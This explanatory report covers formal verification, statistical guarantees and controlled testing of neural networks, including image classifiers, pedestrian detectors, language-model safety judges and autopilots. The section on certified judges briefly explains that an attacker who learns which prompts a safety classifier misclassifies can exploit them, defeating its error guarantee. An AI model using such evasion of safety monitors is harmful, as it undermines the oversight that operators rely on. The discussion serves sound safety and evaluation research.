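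Researchers make networks easier to verify by training them to keep the calculated limits tight. The table gives results for four such networks on two standard sets of small photographs. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and proved | Verifier ran out of time |
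|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ladner and colleagues describe these networks as state of the art for certified robustness. Ordinary networks label more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 correctly, so making a network provable lowers its accuracy considerably, even at two brightness steps. At eight steps, a change people still hardly notice, the network's answer is provably correct for little more than a third of the images.

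The first two rows also show that certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. The wide network classifies more images correctly, but the verifier proves robustness for fewer of them. If every unfinished case turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the narrower one 72.6, so it is not known which network is more robust.

Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer. The program with the most wrong answers, 955, had a late bug that made its counterexamples faulty. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong answers. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a set of problems whose designers had hidden counterexamples in some of the networks. These counts include both false proofs and faulty or missing counterexamples,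 so they do not show how often the programs "proved" something untrue.

Some false proofs probably go unnoticed. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported a proof for all 200 claims, far more than any rival. But the problem set's designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a program that answered "proved" every time would have matched ACT's score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The organisers hope eventually to require every program to output its proofs so that a separate checker can examine them, as with proofs in Isabelle or Lean. That would help with programs like vibecheck, the runner-up, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, although the organisers found no wrong answers from it.

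### Tested robustness and proved robustness

Most claims of robustness come from tests in which researchers search for a small change to an input that alters the network's answer. A failed search does not prove that no such change exists.

In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, re-examined nine defences meant to make image classifiers robust. All nine came from papers that had passed peer review at a leading machine-learning conference, and the developers of each had tested it against attacks and reported good results. Athalye and his colleagues defeated six of the defences completely and a seventh in part. They left out defences that came with a proof, because a better attack cannot overturn a valid proof of robustness.

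The share of images that survive every known attack is an upper limit on a network's true robustness, and it falls whenever somebody finds a better attack. Certified accuracy, which comes from proofs, is a lower limit, and it rises as verifiers improve. If the two figures are close, they show roughly how robust the network is, but if they are far apart, the higher one is unreliable.

High accuracy on ordinary photographs reveals little about how a network handles slightly altered ones. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns three compact networks that recognise traffic signs, the best of which labelled 96.5 per cent of German test images correctly. The set contains 45 claims of robustness, covering three randomly chosen images per network and five sizes of change. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, and no program proved any. Nine images are a small sample, and the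 larger changes make a demanding test.

### Rounding and the running network

A verifier usually treats arithmetic as exact, whereas a computer rounds nearly every result. In exact arithmetic, *y* in the small network above is never less than 0.2. But given *x*₁ = 0.4 and *x*₂ = 0.1, a computer using standard double-precision numbers calculates 0.4 − 0.1 as 0.30000000000000004 and then *y* as 0.19999999999999996, so the program violates the bound *y* ≥ 0.2 even though the proof is correct for exact arithmetic.

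To find out whether this matters in practice, Murray tested three image classifiers with a Lipschitz-based certifier that has a machine-checked proof. For all three, he found pairs of images that the certifier had ruled out, but the images in each pair were at most about two millionths of a unit apart. People normally want certificates for distances of 0.14 to 0.3, and at those distances his search found no false certificate for any ordinary test image.

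Murray got a different result when he assumed that an adversary controlled the network's weights. He altered the three networks in a way that reduced the accuracy of each by less than two percentage points. The certifier's assessment of them did not change, but his search now found false certificates at the normal distances, for 24 of the 9,549 certified images of handwritten digits and 7.9 per cent of the certified images from CIFAR-10. The true numbers may be higher because the search was not exhaustive. Szász and colleagues, using other deliberately altered networks, concluded more broadly that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for the network as deployed.

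So rounding is a serious worry when a company buys a network from a stranger, but a minor one when it verifies a network it trained itself. Murray deals with rounding by adding an allowance for it to the check, which reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on his CIFAR-10 network. A computer has checked the theorems behind the allowance, but not the Python program that applies them.

Rounding also makes it harder to say what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules slightly, so the organisers could mark two programs correct even when one proved a claim and the other refuted it. In 2026 they required the altered input to obey the limits exactly, and ran every network on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another version.

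### Specifying a pedestrian

Suppose a verifier proves, accounting for rounding error, that a pedestrian detector is robust at each of 10,000 test images. The proof establishes only that the detector's label stays the same under small changes to each image, so someone must already have looked at the images and decided that each contains a person. A network that mistakes a lamp post for a person may also be provably robust at that image.

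The proof also covers only small changes to those 10,000 images, and the changes that matter on a road are larger. If a man in a dark coat standing against a white wall moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along his outline change by up to 255 brightness steps, more than a hundred times the change the proof covers. An image of the next pedestrian will differ even more. To get from "robust at 66 per cent of the test images" to a claim about future images, engineers need statistics and a reason to believe the future images will resemble the test set.

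Wing makes this explicit in her formula for verifying a learned system, which replaces the environment *E* with *D*, a description of the data that the network will receive. That description has to include data nobody has seen, so whoever writes it must assume something about how the unseen data relates to the training data. For pedestrians, *D* would have to cover how every person looks on every street and in every kind of weather.

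Researchers have tried specifications closer to real changes. In one competition problem set, a camera moves slightly in a room that the set's designers had scanned in 3D. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 claims, but the movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of its 72 claims and found counterexamples to the rest. These proofs apply to the images the second network generates, so someone still has to compare those images with real slanted handwriting. A street scene would need a far more elaborate generator, and engineers could check it only by observation.

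In object detection, the specification can fall far short of what people want. For this task, the competition uses a much smaller version of YOLO, a well-known type of detector, that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. The specification requires that at least one box the network draws still identifies the same object after any permitted change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 such claims. This is good progress for detectors, but the specification covers only objects marked in advance, and a car also needs to notice people nobody has marked.

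ACAS Xu avoids most of these difficulties because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. An engineer can define a dangerous encounter in those terms, and the proof covers every encounter that fits the definition. The proof also depends on the numbers being right, and some other system has to supply them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, sets out the most ambitious plan for dealing with the missing specification. It proposes that developers of high-stakes AI build three things. The first is a *world model*, which explicitly describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The second is a safety specification, which states in the terms of the world model which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the system meets the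 specification if the world model is accurate. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm.

For a self-driving car, the world model would include people, vehicles and the friction of the road, and the specification could limit the chance of hitting anyone. The specification would no longer mention pixels, which is an improvement, but the world model would have to describe how people appear in camera images. The problem of defining a pedestrian would therefore move from the specification to the world model.

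Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals "speculative". They argue that to guarantee a system avoids faults, engineers must thoroughly understand both the system and its surroundings, and have a way to make sure that they have applied that understanding correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning at present. They would rather assume that the learned parts will sometimes fail and surround them with simpler components that limit the damage.

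The proposal includes replies to doubts like these. One objection is that nobody could write so large a world model, and the reply is that AI systems could help write the model, the specification and the proof, while people audit the results. AI systems already write proofs about software, so the suggestion that they could help with the proof has become more plausible since 2024. Auditing the model and the specification is harder to delegate. A person reading a long machine-written specification could misunderstand it, as the programmers did in Leveson's chemical reactor example, and the proof checker would not detect the mistake.

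They answer the objection that any world model will be wrong somewhere by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty and err on the side of caution. Engineers already do this, but a car that allows for every possible misreading of its cameras might be too cautious to drive at all.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also points out that the verifier need not analyse the network itself. The network could propose a plan, a checker could test that plan against the world model, and a simpler controller could take over if the plan failed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar design, so the two sides disagree more about how much it could guarantee than about the design itself. The checker would still have to know where the people are, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is difficult to build such safeguards without using machine learning to perceive the surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed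 Safe AI* sets out a research programme and does not present a working car that solves this problem.

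## Statistical guarantees for learned models

Suppose a verifier proves that a network is robust on 6,600 of 10,000 photographs chosen at random from the same source that will supply future ones. Then the verifier could very probably prove robustness on between 64.6 and 67.4 per cent of the future photographs. Learned models can therefore have statistical guarantees, although people sometimes claim they have none. These guarantees are theorems, and their value depends on their assumptions.

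Shaw describes the output of generative AI as "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a phrase from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. In a PAC guarantee, "approximately" allows for a margin of error, and "probably" allows for the small chance that an unlucky sample has put the true figure outside that margin. Shaw reasonably doubts such assurances, but some are much tighter than others, and some rest on assumptions that engineers can check.

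### Testing on fresh cases

The simplest guarantee comes from testing a finished network on cases that played no part in its training. Let *p* be the network's true error rate, meaning the chance that it gets a case wrong when somebody draws the case at random from the conditions of use. Testers draw *n* such cases independently and find that the network gets a fraction *p̂* of them wrong. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how often the two figures differ by *ε* or more:

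P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²)

The proof has three steps. Call the number of errors above the expected number *np* the excess.

1. Take any positive number *s*. The excess reaches *nε* exactly when e^(*s* × excess) reaches e^(*snε*). A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. So the chance of so large an excess is at most the average of e^(*s* × excess), divided by e^(*snε*).
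2. Because the cases are independent, that average is a product with one factor for each case. Hoeffding showed that no factor can be larger than e^(*s*²/8), so the chance is at most e^(*ns*²/8 − *snε*).
3. This is smallest when *s* = 4*ε*, which gives e^(−2*nε*²). The same argument covers a shortfall of errors, so the total chance is at most twice that.

To get a margin that holds with 95 per cent confidence, set the right-hand side of the inequality to 0.05 and solve for *ε*:

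*ε* = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2*n*)

With 10,000 test cases, *ε* is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the network gets 8 per cent of them wrong, its true error rate is probably between 6.6 and 9.4 per cent. If many teams ran such tests, at most about one in twenty would measure an error rate that differed from the true one by more than *ε*.

This calculation, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, does not depend on the network's size or how it was trained. That is a great advantage, because theory predicts little about how neural networks behave. Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that most attempts to analyze networks fail because they have millions or trillions of parameters and layers of nonlinear functions, and because real data is messy. To use the inequality, testers only need to check whether each of the network's outputs is right or wrong.

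The testers have to draw the cases independently. Suppose the 10,000 cases are video frames from only ten drives, and the detector either works or fails for the whole of each drive. The testers then have ten independent cases, and the margin is 43 points. Real drives are less extreme, but consecutive frames are nearly always alike, so counting each frame as a separate case makes a test look more precise than it is.

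The cases also have to be fresh. If a team tests 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best, that network's score may be partly due to luck. For a guarantee that holds for all 1,000 networks at once, the team can divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally among them. This replaces 0.05 in the formula with 0.00005 and widens the margin to 2.3 points. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of networks.

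Testing more cases narrows the margin, but halving it to half a percentage point takes 40,000 cases. Even that margin is too wide for a task that allows one failure in a billion hours, so testers need a different calculation for very rare failures.

### Guarantees from the training data

Labelled cases are expensive, so developers would like to train on all of them and still get a guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality does not directly provide one, because training selected the network for its success on those same cases.

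In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how misleading training error can be. They trained standard networks on 50,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but on new photographs they did no better than chance, which is 10 per cent correct with ten classes. Networks of the same design trained on the true labels also fitted the training data perfectly, but they did well on new photographs.

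Neither a perfect training score nor the design of the network is enough to tell learning from memorising. A bound on error on new data that covers every function the network could represent must include functions that only memorise the training data, so it allows almost any error rate. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), classical bounds are often vacuous for large language models, largely because they have so many parameters.

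*PAC-Bayes* bounds avoid this by treating some functions as more plausible than others before anyone sees the data. The simplest version extends the example of the 1,000 networks, but the shares of the 5 per cent are unequal. A function that somebody can describe in *b* bits, using a code fixed in advance, gets the fraction 2^(−*b*) of the total. With 95 per cent confidence, the following then holds for every function at once, including whichever one the training procedure selects:

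true error ≤ training error + √((*b* ln 2 + ln(1/0.05)) / 2*n*)

With 10,000 training cases, a network that takes 100 bits to describe has a margin of 6 percentage points, while one that takes 100,000 bits has a margin of 186 points, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Networks that memorise random labels need long descriptions, so the bound gives them no useful guarantee. The general PAC-Bayes theorem also covers random mixtures of functions and other ways of dividing the shares.

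A large language model takes billions of bits to describe. But developers usually start from a network somebody else has already trained, and only the changes they make with their own data count towards *b*. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, used this to certify "judges", language models that classify another system's responses as safe or unsafe. They adapted five existing judges, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, to four collections of labelled examples. In the most compact version, the changes to one of the largest judges took only 80 bits to describe.

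The table gives the range across the five judges. "Ordinary" means LoRA, a standard method of fine-tuning, and "compact" means the small adjustments.

| Collection | Labelled cases for training | Measured error, ordinary | Measured error, compact | Guaranteed limit, compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
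| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the guaranteed limits were within two percentage points of the measured error, which is tight for a bound that uses no held-out data. The ordinary judges made fewer mistakes, but their descriptions were between 0.8 and 28 million bits long, so their guaranteed limit on error was 100 per cent on every collection. As with the provably robust image networks, developers have to give up some accuracy to get the guarantee.

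Testing an ordinary judge on held-out data may give a tighter guarantee than PAC-Bayes. If a developer held back a tenth of the BeaverTails cases, Hoeffding's inequality would give a one-sided margin of 0.7 points. An ordinary judge that did about as well when trained on the remaining nine-tenths would then have a guaranteed error limit of around 15 per cent, lower than any in the table. Even with only 792 cases in Egida, the same calculation gives a limit of roughly 25 per cent, compared with 36 per cent at best in the table. Lamb and colleagues compared the two methods only for the compact judges. They found that PAC-Bayes gave the tighter limit when they held back little data, but held-out testing overtook it at about 10 per cent of the data on the two small collections and 1 per cent on Aegis.

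A held-out test is often the better choice for someone who only wants a number for a network's performance on new cases. PAC-Bayes also partly explains that performance by linking it to the simplicity of what the network learned. A held-out test doesn't account for simplicity, so its margin of error is the same whether the adjustment made in training takes a thousand bits to describe or a million.

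Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to a language model that writes out solutions to problems. They trained a four-billion-parameter model without restriction, rewarding it for answers that a program could check. They then used it to teach a copy in which only 3,984 numbers could change, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. For mathematics, the result took 7,726 bits to describe, so with 456,285 training questions the formula above gives a margin of 7.7 percentage points. After smaller allowances for sampling, the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

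Researchers have also found bounds for pretraining, in which a language model learns from scratch to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The tokens are not independent, since each depends on the ones before it. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) deal with this by considering how well the model would do if each token were redrawn while the text before it stayed the same.

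Finzi and colleagues measure error in nats, a unit of uncertainty. A typical training loss of 2 nats per token equals the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Their bound adds about 1.8 nats, which raises the number of tokens to about 45. Blind guessing would mean choosing among 50,000, so the bound is loose but far from vacuous. It covers only the prediction of the next token in text like the training data. A language model could satisfy it and still give false or dangerous answers, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of generated text may matter more.

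### Sets of possible answers

An overall error rate gives a driver or a braking controller little help with the current camera image. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns each of a network's predictions into a set of possible answers. Users choose how often the set may leave out the true answer.

Suppose they allow this 10 per cent of the time, and that the network gives each possible label a probability.

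1. They collect 999 labelled images that the network did not train on, and give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true label. A high score means that the network considered the truth unlikely.
2. They sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new image, the prediction set includes every label whose score would be 0.85 or less, meaning every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives "pedestrian" 0.70, "cyclist" 0.20 and "lamp post" 0.10, the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}.

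The proof starts from the fact that the new image also has a true label and therefore a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. If it is in one of the first 900 places, it is no higher than the threshold and the set contains the true label. The chance of this is 90 per cent, and ties between scores can only raise it.

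This argument works for any network, however bad. A poor network produces larger sets, and a useless one may list nearly every label for every image. The size of the sets therefore matters as well as how often they contain the true label. A controller could brake whenever "pedestrian" is in the set, but the car would hardly move if the set included "pedestrian" at every lamp post.

The 90 per cent is also an average, both over images and over the possible choices of the 999 calibration images. For one particular choice, the true figure usually falls between 88 and 92 per cent. The average over images hides much larger differences. Suppose nine-tenths of the images come from daytime and a tenth from night. If the sets contain the truth for 95 per cent of the daytime images and only 45 per cent of the night ones, the overall figure is

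0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

and the guarantee holds, though at night more than half of the sets are wrong.

Engineers can fix this by calibrating day and night separately, with a threshold for each. They need enough labelled images from both, and they have to think of the groups in advance. Dividing the night images further, by whether people wear reflective clothing or use wheelchairs, leaves fewer images in each group. Before the method can set a threshold, a group needs at least nine calibration images for a 10 per cent allowance and at least 999,999 for an allowance of one in a million.

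### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

Sometimes people need a reliable average and can accept errors in individual cases. For example, a city might want to know what share of its pavements are obstructed. It has a million street photographs and a neural network that can process them all, but it can only pay people to check a thousand.

In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a method for this called *prediction-powered inference*. The city runs the network on every photograph, and people label a random thousand. The estimate is

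average prediction − average of (prediction − true label) on the labelled photographs

Suppose the network classifies 40 per cent of all the photographs as showing a blocked pavement. On the labelled ones, its predictions are 3 percentage points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 37 per cent.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the correction, because a million predictions pin down their own average very precisely. If the individual corrections have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95 per cent margin is

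1.96 × 0.3 / √1000 = 0.019

or about 1.9 points. For a network that answers only yes or no, this corresponds to a mistake in about 9 per cent of the photographs. If the city ignored the network and used the thousand labels alone, the standard deviation would be √(0.37 × 0.63) = 0.48 and the margin 3.0 points. It would need about 2,600 labels to match the precision it gets with the network's help.

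The city doesn't have to trust the network. If the predictions are biased, the labelled sample reveals the bias and the correction removes it. If they are nearly random, the corrections vary so much that the margin can be wider than with labels alone, and the city would see that too. Later versions of the method give less weight to a poor network. But these margins are approximations that work well for large samples, whereas Hoeffding's bound holds at any sample size. The result also covers only the city as a whole, so a resident who asks about one street still gets the network's unreliable answer.

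AI developers can use the same arithmetic when they have one language model grade another's answers. If the judge grades 100,000 answers and people grade a random thousand of them, developers can correct the judge's overall average by the average difference between the human grades and the judge's grades on that thousand.

### No free lunch

The guarantees so far apply to particular networks or estimates. None shows that one learning method is better than another in general, and the well-known *no-free-lunch theorems* seem to rule that out.

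Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a breakfast example. Each morning somebody predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules, such as "always tasty" or "the same as yesterday". Each rule makes no mistakes in one of the histories, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. Averaged over the eight histories, each rule is wrong half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of yesterday's result.

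David Wolpert proved the best-known versions of the No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s. Suppose two scientists choose from the same collection of learning algorithms, one keeping the algorithm that does best on held-out data and the other keeping the one that does worst. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert argues that the theorems leave no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

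Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this conclusion depends on treating every history as equally likely. Under that assumption, yesterday's oatmeal carries no information about today's, so the assumption itself rules out learning, and all algorithms do equally badly as a result. Wolpert has answered critics that they must justify any other assumption about the world, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that he must justify his own first and has not done so.

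They do accept a weaker result that needs no assumption about how likely each history is. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has a bias towards some patterns over others. But they argue that many standard methods also take a second input, a class of candidate functions that the user chooses for the task. The user thus supplies the bias, and learning theory can then show that a method does about as well as that class allows. In this sense, choosing the function with the fewest training errors is better than choosing the one with the most.

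Their reply answers Wolpert's conclusion well, though it works better for small classes of functions than for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues found that a large network can represent functions that fit random labels, so choosing the network's design excludes very few functions. Much of the useful bias must come from elsewhere, such as the training procedure, and nobody has written that bias down as a class of functions.

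The theorems also do not weaken the held-out test. If each case had one of two labels, assigned at random with equal probability, a tester who drew fresh cases from the same source as future ones would correctly measure an error rate of about 50 per cent.

### When future cases differ

All these guarantees require future cases to be like the ones in the sample. Usually, both must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Conformal prediction requires only the slightly weaker condition that every order of the cases is equally likely, but a change in the weather violates that too. Engineers often know of specific reasons why future cases will differ from the sample.

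Lamb and colleagues certify a judge only for one fixed source of prompts and responses. If the operator changes the monitored chatbot's instructions or replaces the chatbot with a newer one, somebody has to certify the judge again. An attacker can do more damage than such an update, because a judge with a guaranteed error rate of 17 per cent still misclassifies some responses, and a person who discovers which prompts lead to them can send only those prompts. The theorem holds only for the original mix of prompts, so it does not limit the judge's error rate during such an attack.

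Parts of a guarantee can survive a change if people know enough about what changed. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 4 per cent of people by day and 20 per cent at night. In a Californian test where a tenth of the images come from night, it misses 5.6 per cent. If 60 per cent of the images in a Norwegian winter come from night, engineers can recalculate the figure as

0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 20% = 13.6%

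without labelling a single Norwegian image. But this works only if a Norwegian night is like a Californian one, and snow on the road may make it different.

A cruder calculation requires less knowledge. Suppose the detector misses at most 10 per cent of people under the old conditions, and at most 5 per cent of the new cases are unlike anything in the test. Even if the detector misses all of those, it misses no more than 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5 per cent overall. The test data cannot justify the 5 per cent limit, so that requires separate evidence.

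The most dependable remedy is to collect labelled cases from the new conditions. Zhu and colleagues show that a bound like Hoeffding's then applies to the new cases, with no penalty for the length of the network's description, because the developers chose the network before seeing them. A thousand independent Norwegian images would give a margin of 4.3 points, whatever data the detector was trained on. But the developers can't collect images of a Norwegian winter until it arrives, so they must either wait for the images before deploying the detector or use it in its first snowfall without a guarantee.

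## Controlled tests of learned systems

Developers can simulate a Norwegian winter instead of waiting for one, or repeat one awkward situation fifty times with a real car on a closed track. In controlled tests like these, the testers choose the situations, so they can study dangerous moments that a car on the road might not encounter for years. However, the results depend on how well they choose those situations.

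### What a test must satisfy

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, set out when a test counts as evidence. Testers must state what they assume about the system and how they will check it. They must define a pass in a way that doesn't depend on personal judgement, and others must be able to reproduce the result. A system with some randomness won't do exactly the same thing twice, so *Testing System Intelligence* requires only that two equally thorough sets of tests give similar scores.

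Even a reproducible test can mislead by producing a *false rejection*, in which a system fails a test it could not have passed. Many programs for testing self-driving cars control the surrounding traffic to provoke accidents, and they can easily provoke one that no driver could avoid. Li and colleagues cite one such program, AV-Fuzzer, which produced 192 accidents. Researchers who examined them by hand blamed the surrounding cars for 151.

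In a *false acceptance*, a system passes a test without showing the ability being tested. In an example from Li and colleagues, a test car is about to merge onto a main road while another car approaches on that road at the same speed. The two collide only if their distances from the merging point differ by 10 metres or less. If the test car starts 50 metres from the merging point and the testers place the other car at random within 100 metres of that point, a test car with no sensors will pass 80 per cent of the tests. Li and colleagues therefore treat a test as relevant only if the test car would fail by keeping its speed.

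To avoid both errors, they calculate the hardest case the car can still handle. Suppose the test car is 10 metres from where its route crosses a main road, travelling at 5 metres per second. It can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 5. Another car is approaching on the main road at the speed limit of 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), and a third vehicle has stopped on the far side, in the test car's path.

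1. If the test car accelerates all the way, it reaches the crossing point in 1.53 seconds, at 8.1 metres per second.
2. The approaching car covers 21.4 metres in that time. If it starts any closer than that, the test car has to wait.
3. From 8.1 metres per second, the test car needs 6.5 metres to stop, so the stopped vehicle must be at least that far beyond the crossing point.
4. If the test car keeps its speed instead, it arrives after 2 seconds, in which the approaching car covers 28 metres. If the approaching car starts further away than that, the test car gets through without reacting, and the test is irrelevant.

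In the hardest case where the car can still go safely, the approaching car is 21.4 metres away and the stopped vehicle is 6.5 metres beyond the crossing. These distances are calculated as if each car were a point, so a real test has to allow for the cars' lengths. Moving either vehicle further away makes the case easier, in the sense that every manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe.

### Eight autopilots in simulation

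Li and colleagues ran such tests on eight autopilots with publicly available code. Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots built into the simulators Carla and LGSVL are modular, with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser, and LMDrive, are end-to-end designs, in which neural networks do most of the processing between the camera image and the controls. MILE's network sets the steering and acceleration directly. The other three produce a path that a conventional controller follows.

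Each autopilot faced four situations: merging onto a main road, changing lanes, crossing an intersection with yield signs, and crossing one with traffic lights. The researchers varied the other vehicles' distances around the hardest case. A good autopilot waits when there is too little room and goes when there is enough.

The percentages in the table are shares of the test cases. The plain figures count failures at the switch from waiting to going, which usually happened because the autopilot set off when the approaching car was too close. "Easier" marks failures in cases that were easier than one the autopilot had already passed.

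| Autopilot | Merging | Lane change | Yield signs | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (modular) | 0.8% | 29.4%; easier 3.9% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware (modular) | 18.0% | never went | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| Carla (modular) | 9.0% | 17.5%; never went from 2 of 4 starts | 47.5% | never went from 2 of 4 starts |
| LGSVL (modular) | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | unsafe throughout |
| InterFuser (end-to-end) | 5.1%; easier 1.7% | 12.5%; easier 3.8% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
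| MILE (end-to-end) | 9.5% | never went | 60.3% | 16.0%; easier 7.3% |
| Transfuser (end-to-end) | 6.8%; easier 4.2% | never went | 71.5% | never went |
| LMDrive (end-to-end) | 2.5%; easier 4.9% | never went | unsafe throughout | unsafe throughout |

Apollo also waited needlessly in 12.7 per cent of the merging cases. For LMDrive at yield signs, the paper's table lists unsafe behaviour from both starting states, but its text mentions only one.

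All four end-to-end autopilots failed cases that were easier than ones they had passed, but only one of the four modular autopilots did. This difference does not make the modular autopilots safe, because all four misjudged the switch in about half or more of the yield-sign cases. The researchers placed many cases close to the switch, where mistakes are most likely, so none of these percentages is an accident rate for ordinary driving.

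These are research systems running in a simulator, so the results do not show how a commercial robotaxi would perform. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the end-to-end autopilots had top speeds of only 14 to 23 km/h, even on an empty motorway. The two groups also differ in many ways besides their use of learning, including who built them and why, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of learning.

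### Why a hard test does not cover the easy ones

Engineers have long tested for the worst case. If a bridge holds a 40-tonne lorry, they can infer that it will hold a bicycle. Li and colleagues call an autopilot *rational* if passing a hard case similarly implies passing every easier one. Five of the eight autopilots are not rational by that definition.

Some of the failures in easier cases could be due to chance. The simulator did not always give an autopilot the same sensor data in the same situation, so the researchers ran each case five times for the end-to-end autopilots. When InterFuser was merging with plenty of room, it crashed in roughly one run in a hundred, and the crashes were spread over four cases. If the risk were one in a hundred everywhere, an autopilot would get through five runs of a hard case without a crash 95 per cent of the time, and might then crash in an easier case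 even though that case was no more dangerous.

Chance cannot explain all of these failures. In one lane-change test, the approaching car had already reached the point where the two paths met, so InterFuser had to wait. It waited safely in all five runs with the stopped vehicle 320 metres ahead, and again at 400 metres, but at 360 metres it hit the approaching car all five times. The stopped vehicle was more than a minute's drive away at InterFuser's top speed, so it should not have affected whether InterFuser pulled out.

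Li and colleagues found similar inconsistencies when they added vehicles that should not have affected the autopilot's decision. LMDrive merged successfully ahead of a car 35 metres from the merging point. When they put a second car behind that one, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Autopilots have also passed a test and then failed it after researchers rotated the whole scene on the map, leaving every distance and speed unchanged.

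It hardly matters to the person approving such a system whether the cause is chance or some quirk of the network. Either way, passing the hardest test does not establish that the car can handle the easier situations, which make up most of its driving.

### Restarting a manoeuvre halfway

Conventional testing also relies on the assumption that if a run succeeds, a run started from any point along it would succeed too. If a car brakes safely from 30 metres per second, it passes through 27.5, so testers would like to conclude that it can also brake safely when it starts at 27.5. Li and colleagues call an autopilot *determinate* if it behaves the same way from a given position and speed, whether it starts there or arrives there mid-manoeuvre.

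A car that always brakes at the same rate *b* meets this condition. Slowing from *v*₀ to *v*₁ takes (*v*₀² − *v*₁²) / 2*b* metres, and stopping from *v*₁ takes another *v*₁² / 2*b*. These add up to *v*₀² / 2*b*, the distance for stopping from *v*₀, so it makes no difference where the testers start measuring.

Every autopilot except LGSVL failed this test for braking, and all eight failed it for acceleration. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it reached that speed while slowing down from 30. For Autoware the difference was 22 metres. The Carla autopilot crossed an intersection safely from a start at 5 metres per second. When the researchers restarted it from a state it had passed through on that run, it accelerated less and hit the approaching car.

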